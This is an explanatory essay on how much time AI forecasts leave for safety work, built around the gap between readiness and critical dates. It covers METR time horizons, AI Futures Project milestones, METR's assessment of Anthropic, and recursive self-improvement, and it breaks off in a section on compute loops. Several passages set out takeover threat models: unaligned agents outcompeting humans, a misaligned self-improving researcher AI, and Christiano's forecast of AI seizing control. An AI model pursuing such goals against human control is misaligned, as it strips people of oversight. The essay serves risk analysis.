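# How much time AI timelines leave for safety work

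## What the time margin is and how it is measured

The time margin of AI safety work, also called slack, is the interval between two dates. The readiness date is the day by which people have done the safety work that very capable AI requires, checked it, and applied it to the systems that matter. The critical date is the last day on which finished safety work can still change the outcome. The margin is the difference:

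margin = critical date − readiness date

A margin of six months means that the safety work is in place six months before it would have been too late, and a negative margin means that it comes too late. Safety work here includes research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), tests for dangerous behaviour, protection of the models against theft, and the rules or agreements that get developers to use these measures. The work is meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI systems that people can no longer control. People disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, but one can ask about the margin without settling that, just as an engineer can ask whether a flood barrier will be finished before the rainy season without knowing how hard it will rain.

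An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach some stated capability. Measuring the time margin also requires an estimate of how long the safety work will take. Two forecasters who both expect superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) in ten years have very different margins if one thinks the work needs three years and the other thinks it needs twelve. The margin also depends on how far the critical date is from the date AI reaches the forecast capability, because people may lose the power to steer events well before superintelligence exists or keep it for a while afterwards.

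The readiness date is easy to set too early. Suppose a research group publishes a paper in month 14 showing that a new training method prevents some dangerous behaviour, other groups confirm the result in month 17, and the leading developers build the method into their systems in month 20. The readiness date is month 20, six months after the paper came out.

### Slack in project planning

The idea of slack comes from the critical path method, which Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s to schedule large projects. A planner lists the activities in a project, how long each takes, and which must wait for which. Working forward from the start gives the earliest date each activity can finish. Working backward from the end gives the latest date it can finish without delaying the project. The gap between these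 dates is the activity's slack, or total float. Suppose the foundations, frame and roof of a house take 22 weeks in sequence, and the windows, which go in last, take 15 weeks to make. The window order can slip by seven weeks without delaying the house, but a week's delay to the foundations delays the house by a week. The longest chain of dependent activities is the critical path. *The Critical Path Method*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, advises managers to watch "near-critical" activities as well, since a small delay can use up the little float they have.

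Float can be positive, zero or negative. GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* explains that float is negative when the fixed finish date is earlier than the date the work can finish, and that its size is the time the project must recover. Safety work on AI resembles this case because the people doing the work do not choose the deadline. But a contractor can look up the deadline in the contract, whereas the critical date for AI is a forecast, and people may recognise it only after it has passed, if at all.

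Activities in a chain also share float, so a delay in one leaves less for those that follow. If the margin is four months and a research team overruns by three, the people who test and install the method have one month of margin left between them. For this reason, GAO warns managers not to treat float as a contingency reserve. The guide separates total float from free float, which is how long an activity can be delayed before it holds up the next one. An activity can slip two days without delaying the end of the project and still push back the next activity by two days.

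The accuracy of a float figure depends on the schedule behind it. GAO's *Best Practice 7* lists missing steps and unrealistic durations among the things that distort float, and treats an unreasonably high float as a sign that a dependency may be missing. An estimate of the time margin for AI safety will likewise be too high if it omits a necessary step, such as a second developer adopting the method.

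### The milestones in forecasts, and METR's time horizon

Forecasts of AI progress need milestones precise enough for people to agree on whether AI has reached them. Many current milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all the coding at a company trying to build general AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) restates this as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next stage adds research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which fully automates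 AI research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company at roughly this point would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In the last stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists at nearly all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate white-collar work. Artificial superintelligence is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, going from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration stalls until developers have more computing power. Because this time varies, the date of SAR gives only a rough idea of when superintelligence would arrive.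 Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

To date these milestones, forecasters have most often used the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

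METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a human. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

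The figures are also rough. A METR (2026) note by one of the original paper's main authors gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. As models improved, the test had too few tasks long enough to measure them, and until the autumn of 2026 METR regarded any reading above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models still did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, it says that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most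 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the horizon measures benchmark performance and that extrapolating it greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

Estimating the margin from a time horizon requires converting the horizon to a milestone and then the milestone to the critical date. The first conversion is shaky. Lifland and colleagues think it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. METR points out that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, the one that sets how much easier each further doubling of the horizon becomes, can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the second conversion. The milestones describe what AI can do and whom a company would still employ, but not how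 much humans can still change.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that forecasters should ask when the point of no return will come, rather than when AI will take over. The point of no return is when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He was writing about career planning, where people reasoned that a plan is bad if it pays off only after the year AI might take over. Kokotajlo agreed with the reasoning but objected to the date, because if "takeover" means that AI systems are firmly in political control of the world, the plan may fail long before then.

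His examples show how this could happen while humans still appear to be in charge. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon have their own version, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Once they deploy it, only another unaligned system is strong enough to oppose it. The conquest might take years, but the last chance to prevent it passed while the first system was still contained. The rivals' schedule sets the critical date in this case, so a developer who watches only its own system will misjudge that date.

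In another of his scenarios, which involves no superhuman agent, many weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed up progress. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on AI that political opposition prevents people from slowing it down or keeping it out of positions of power. A safety method that arrives at this stage may work but go unused because no one is willing to make the sacrifices it requires.

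Kokotajlo's remaining scenario requires even less capable AI, which is good at persuasion and not much else. In this scenario, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that every question turns into a fight between factions, and no hope remains of getting governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. He adds that the safety community might break up or become worse at finding the truth. Better technical research would do little about either problem. The margin in this case depends on work such as informing governments, which has to happen before the damage.

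Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord in support. Ord had said that for existential risks in general, the date to focus on is the "time of action", when people can still do something, and that the event itself may come later. His example was climate change, whose effects arrive long after their causes.

The scenarios show that the critical date can come before any visible takeover. The essay doesn't estimate how long before, beyond remarking that it might be years. Kokotajlo also argued, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that the point of no return was reasonably likely to come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster than usual, though he called his arguments inconclusive. In a later review of that post, he said more firmly that the point of no return could fall well before or well after the acceleration, but would probably fall before. If he is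 right, someone who waits for growth statistics to show that AI has become important will probably have waited too long.

Critics object that no single date marks the point of no return, because influence is lost gradually over years and some of it may already be gone. They add that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, suppose a 1 kg ball is dropped and a net can catch it only while its momentum is below 9.8 kg·m/s. The last moment to catch the ball is one second after its release. With a net that has twice that limit, it is two seconds.

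Kokotajlo had already conceded part of this. He wrote that influence might not disappear in a day, and that a gradual loss of control might even have begun years ago. In the post on economic growth, he said that the point of no return probably would not literally be a day. The comparison with the net is a stronger objection than the complaint about gradual loss, and it seems right. It means that different kinds of safety work have different critical dates. A new training method has to be ready before developers train the system it is meant for. An international agreement to halt development could still help after that, for as long as governments can enforce it. The word "date" is still usable if one specifies which intervention it applies to and how much lost influence counts as too much.

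### Several margins from one forecast

The same question of what a forecast counts down to returned in November 2026, when several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observed that they were talking about different things. He lists six periods that people have in mind when they speak of the time left:

- the time until some AI system has a particular capability
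- the time until AI has some impact on the physical world
- the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how events play out
- the time until AI has taken over AI research and humans are in effect out of the loop
- the time until a visible takeover, with AI clearly in charge
- the time until everyone is dead

Mowshowitz thinks it is useful to speak of a point of no return, even though he accepts that the loss of control will be gradual and won't happen at a known moment. He thinks it is useful in the same way to speak of a point at which AI has clearly begun to improve itself in earnest.

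An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. A forecaster expects superintelligence in 36 months. She thinks that people will have lost most of their influence over the outcome by month 24, because by then the leading systems will be too deeply embedded for anyone to withdraw them. The safety work will be ready in month 20, like the training method described earlier. The margin is 24 − 20 = 4 months. Someone who measures from the date of superintelligence gets 36 − 20 = 16 months, four times as much, from the same beliefs. Adding two more of the events on Mowshowitz's list, again with invented dates, gives this table:

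| Event | Month | Months left after the work is ready in month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans out of the loop in AI research | 18 | −2 |
| Point of no return | 24 | 4 |
| Superintelligence | 36 | 16 |
| Visible AI takeover | 40 | 20 |

The negative number in the table matters if the safety work is a method that human researchers must apply while they still direct the training of new systems. The critical date is then month 18, and the work comes two months late. If the work is a measure that company boards or governments can impose from outside, finishing it by month 24 may still be soon enough.

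A margin of four months is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so modest revisions to either can eliminate it. If the work slips by five months, the margin falls to −1 month. If the forecaster moves superintelligence forward from month 36 to month 30 and keeps the point of no return twelve months ahead of it, the critical date becomes month 18 and the margin falls to −2 months, although she has shortened her timeline by only a sixth. In practice, both dates are uncertain, so calculating the margin is harder than this example suggests.

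To account for the objection about gradual loss, suppose influence in the example declines in a straight line, from its full level in month 12 to nothing in month 36. Two-thirds of it remains in month 20 and half in month 24, which is a reasonable place to put the point of no return. Delaying the work from month 20 to month 24 then uses up the whole margin but reduces influence by a sixth of its original level, and each further month of delay removes another twenty-fourth. If influence instead collapses within a few weeks around month 24, for example because a rival deploys an unaligned system, nearly all of it could be lost through the same four-month delay.

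## What current forecasts say about the critical date

The most detailed forecasts we can use to infer the critical date come from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the project's forecasters made their dates much earlier. Their main reason was an estimate METR had published five days before of how fast Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving its AI. Other forecasters put comparable milestones as late as the middle of the century.

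### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same performance from half the computing power, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying any chips. The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how quickly the leading developer reaches that level. From that point, it simulates how automated coders and researchers speed up further progress.

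The first estimate is the hard one, because nobody has built an Automated Coder. The original version relied on METR's time horizons. Its designers related the horizons of existing models to their effective compute, chose a horizon for an Automated Coder, and extended the curve to that point. People disagree about which horizon to choose and how steeply the curve bends, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

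Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the uplift minus one. In the simplest version of their method, this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a needed uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

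The evidence for a present uplift of 2 is mixed. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. If the other inputs stay the same, the formula gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2.

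The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen it to about three and a half months because one of the models behind the increase, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't change the growth rate if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who think growth is slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, he would forecast the Automated Coder for November 2027.

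The date depends less on the needed uplift. The full model uses 32 in its median case, and using 32 instead of 20 in the formula delays the Automated Coder by only about four months. This is the main advantage of using uplift over time horizons, where the threshold is much less certain.

Revenue may indicate how much useful work AI does, since customers should pay more for AI that does more. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that prices probably understate the value of AI because competition from free models pushes them down. By his count, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth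 speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster than before.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. Each forecaster then chose his own weights for the methods. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. All three gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by some point in the first half of 2027, but the dates by which they gave a 90% chance were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from regulation or caution.

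### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

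The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR equates the past year's progress with that of the two years before it.

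METR's overall judgment is less precise than this interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports figures from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its real progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a good deal for the critical date. If part of Anthropic's acceleration is catching up with other companies, the most advanced AI is improving more slowly than Anthropic's curve suggests.

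The acceleration is also hard to see from outside because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. Anthropic had arrived at an acceleration of 1.7 in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5, using data that included fewer of the internal models.

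METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is very uncertain about the 80%, and that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant and seldom leave whole projects to it. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

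METR's figure may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. But Infobae reports that METR thinks the figure could also understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

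Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Mother Jones also raised a question about METR's independence, because METR depends on Anthropic for access and Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project. The co-author declined the offer, which METR itself disclosed, and METR takes no money from AI companies.

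Anthropic's own earlier statements were more modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, its best estimate was just under 2x. It considered a figure above 2x plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5.

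These statements conflict less with METR's estimate than they seem to. Anthropic was asking whether AI had doubled its pace, while METR's headline figure covers acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has still less than doubled the pace. METR did criticize the public August report, saying it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

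In November, OpenAI published data on its own research that are the strongest evidence against applying METR's figure to the whole industry. According to Mother Jones, the data were richer than METR's and showed only a small rise in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not settle whether they are right, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

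### From METR's estimate to SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. The calculation is roughly that a pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the true pace is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

They had not expected anything like 1.7 so soon. In August, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The acceleration is also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although measured capabilities had been behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts their progress at about 65%, and later 75%, of the scenario's pace.

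Researchers must become much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up research overall by a factor of 1.7, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and thinking and coding faster does not give them more of it. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

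To turn the new estimate into a date for SAR, the forecasters extended several trends and also reran their model:

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
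| Automation levels | Anthropic's published shares of research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

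Most of the simple extrapolations lean toward later dates because they leave out the further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research. Self-reported productivity could make the dates too early if staff overrate the help they get. The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic was unusual in some way in 2026, several of the dates are off for the same reason.

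Each run of the AI Futures Model uses its own randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. For the filtered model, the forecasters left the inputs unchanged and discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027, three months later. This is earlier than the simple research-taste extrapolation because the remaining runs include the effect of further automation and usually start from better research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

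February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. It assumes that the AI-driven part is 1.7, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure that puts that part closer to 1.2. The filter also keeps runs that were very unlikely under the model. When an outcome with less than a 4% chance under a model seems to have happened, either an unlikely combination of inputs was right or the model is built wrongly. Filtering corrects only the first problem. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong somewhere and describe their search for the reason as preliminary.

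Their final forecasts don't go as far as the filtered model's. All of them think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, in both cases assuming developers don't deliberately slow down substantially. This is a larger change than a comparison with August suggests. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had been January 2030, and three months later he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027.

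Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and AI was still nowhere near SAR at the end of 2028. He also doubts that METR's report should have changed anyone's views much, since the companies had been saying much the same about themselves for months.

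### Forecasts of takeover and of general AI

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said in the Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run things as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself.

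He thinks much of the risk lies late in the three years or after them, but he sees some even in the next six to twelve months. He expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. He acknowledges that his numbers are subjective, since there is no model or set of past cases to calculate them from. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about 50%. He does not expect them to do so and therefore hopes for better, but he calls the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Many people who share his general worries disagree with his dates. Mother Jones describes the usual view among AI safety groups as a few years rather than a few months.

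Panels of forecasters give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

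The 2050 median also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gives an 80% chance. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and an unconditional median some years later. This calculation is only approximate because it multiplies medians that come from different people. The panel answered about half a year before METR published its assessment, so the panelists might answer differently now.

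The dates on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, fall between the two. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. These forecasts also predate METR's findings.

### Naam's evidence from inside the companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam supports his criticism of benchmark-based forecasts with data published by OpenAI and Google on how well their models do on internal company tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The adjustment raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Estimating this horizon from the capabilities index instead gives a result 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times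 as long as the Google one.

Part of this gap was expected, because METR's task lengths are the times that a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. How fast the gap is changing matters more. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a milestone by about 20 months if real-task horizons doubled every four months. Naam makes the same point about exponential growth but disputes the growth rate. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

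Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, and an assistant can save a researcher a lot of time on ten-minute tasks without completing a week-long one. Short horizons are therefore compatible with an acceleration that has already happened. They are stronger evidence against SAR in 2027, because a SAR must do the entire job, and AI that reliably finishes only 16 minutes of real work in late 2026 would have to improve very quickly to do that within a year. Naam's case is incomplete, though, because it uses almost no data from Anthropic, where the acceleration seems to be strongest. He blames the company for not publishing more.

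### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
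| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | High risk within three years, some within 6–12 months | Realistic policy responses |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | General AI, above the 90th-percentile professional | 2047 (median) | Arrives before 2100 |
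| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | General AI, above the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 (median) | Arrives before 2100 |

Some of the differences between forecasts come only from definitions. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because they are for different kinds of AI, so one person can believe both. The forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project are also compatible, since AI could automate research in 2027 and take over, if it ever does, a year or two later.

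The gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's is mostly a real disagreement, and the panel's demanding definition doesn't explain it. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. TED-AI is at least as hard to reach, because it has to match or beat top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert puts the panel's milestone more than twenty years later. Different assumptions explain some of the gap, because the panel's date allows for regulation, war or a recession, while the project's forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown. The timing of the survey probably explains some more. The rest is a disagreement about whether AI that does well on benchmarks will soon be able to do entire jobs, and Naam's data are direct evidence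 on that question.

None of these milestones is the critical date. Mowshowitz comes closest to giving that date when he says that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027, but probably will not. Christiano's forecast implies a date earlier than the takeover. For the AI Futures Project, the date depends on the kind of safety work. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave humanity in a very bad position. If so, a new alignment method has to be in use before a developer sets a SAR to work on its successors. On their forecast, that deadline probably falls in 2027. Protection against theft may have to come even earlier, because better security would not help once the recipe for training a SAR had been stolen. They expect that China could probably steal that recipe, and perhaps the finished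 model, if a US company trained a SAR in the near future.

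## How automated AI research can shorten the last stretch

Forecasters can get the date of SAR right and still misjudge how much time remains after it. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, progress may become several times faster. The time from SAR to the critical date would then be shorter than past experience suggests, leaving people fewer months to finish the safety work.

### The feedback loop

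In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is intellectual work. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Today's version of the argument usually starts with software. A better training algorithm produces a more capable AI on the same chips, and that AI then does more of the research that finds the next algorithm.

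Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, gives the condition for progress to speed up anyway: each doubling of research input must more than double the output. The next round then starts with more than twice the research capacity and takes less time than the one before.

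A short calculation makes this exact. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If A is the efficiency and I is the research done so far, then A = I^r. With a fixed stock of chips, AI systems do research at a rate proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), which gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

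Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and ten of them take 30 months. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the one before, and ten take 19 months. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and ten take more than six years.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought cites figures of 0.8 to 3.5 from several areas of AI, and a best guess of 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that in recent years software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which also puts r above 1. But these figures come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. In a loop that runs on software alone, the number of chips would hardly change from one round to the next.

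*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could run short, including computing power for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose this waiting takes up 60% of a project's time. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if everything else took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.7. AI might need fewer experiments if it chose better ones, but attempts to estimate how well research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

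Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program uses chips at 50% of their possible efficiency, AI can double that efficiency but no more. Other algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a company gains little from them until it has more chips. Data may be another limit, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Companies can have AI write maths and coding problems, keep the ones whose answers a computer can verify, and train the next model on them. This works much less well for skills a computer can't check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress.

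Each round of the loop also takes time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that capabilities cannot grow toward infinity in a finite time unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. When r exceeds 1, the doublings in the equation above eventually take days and then minutes, even though training a leading model takes about three months. Ord finds that such explosive growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

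### Loops that run through chips

If software alone cannot keep progress accelerating, AI could still speed up the supply of computing power. Forethought separates three loops and gives very rough chances that each would lead to accelerating progress once AI had fully automated the work:

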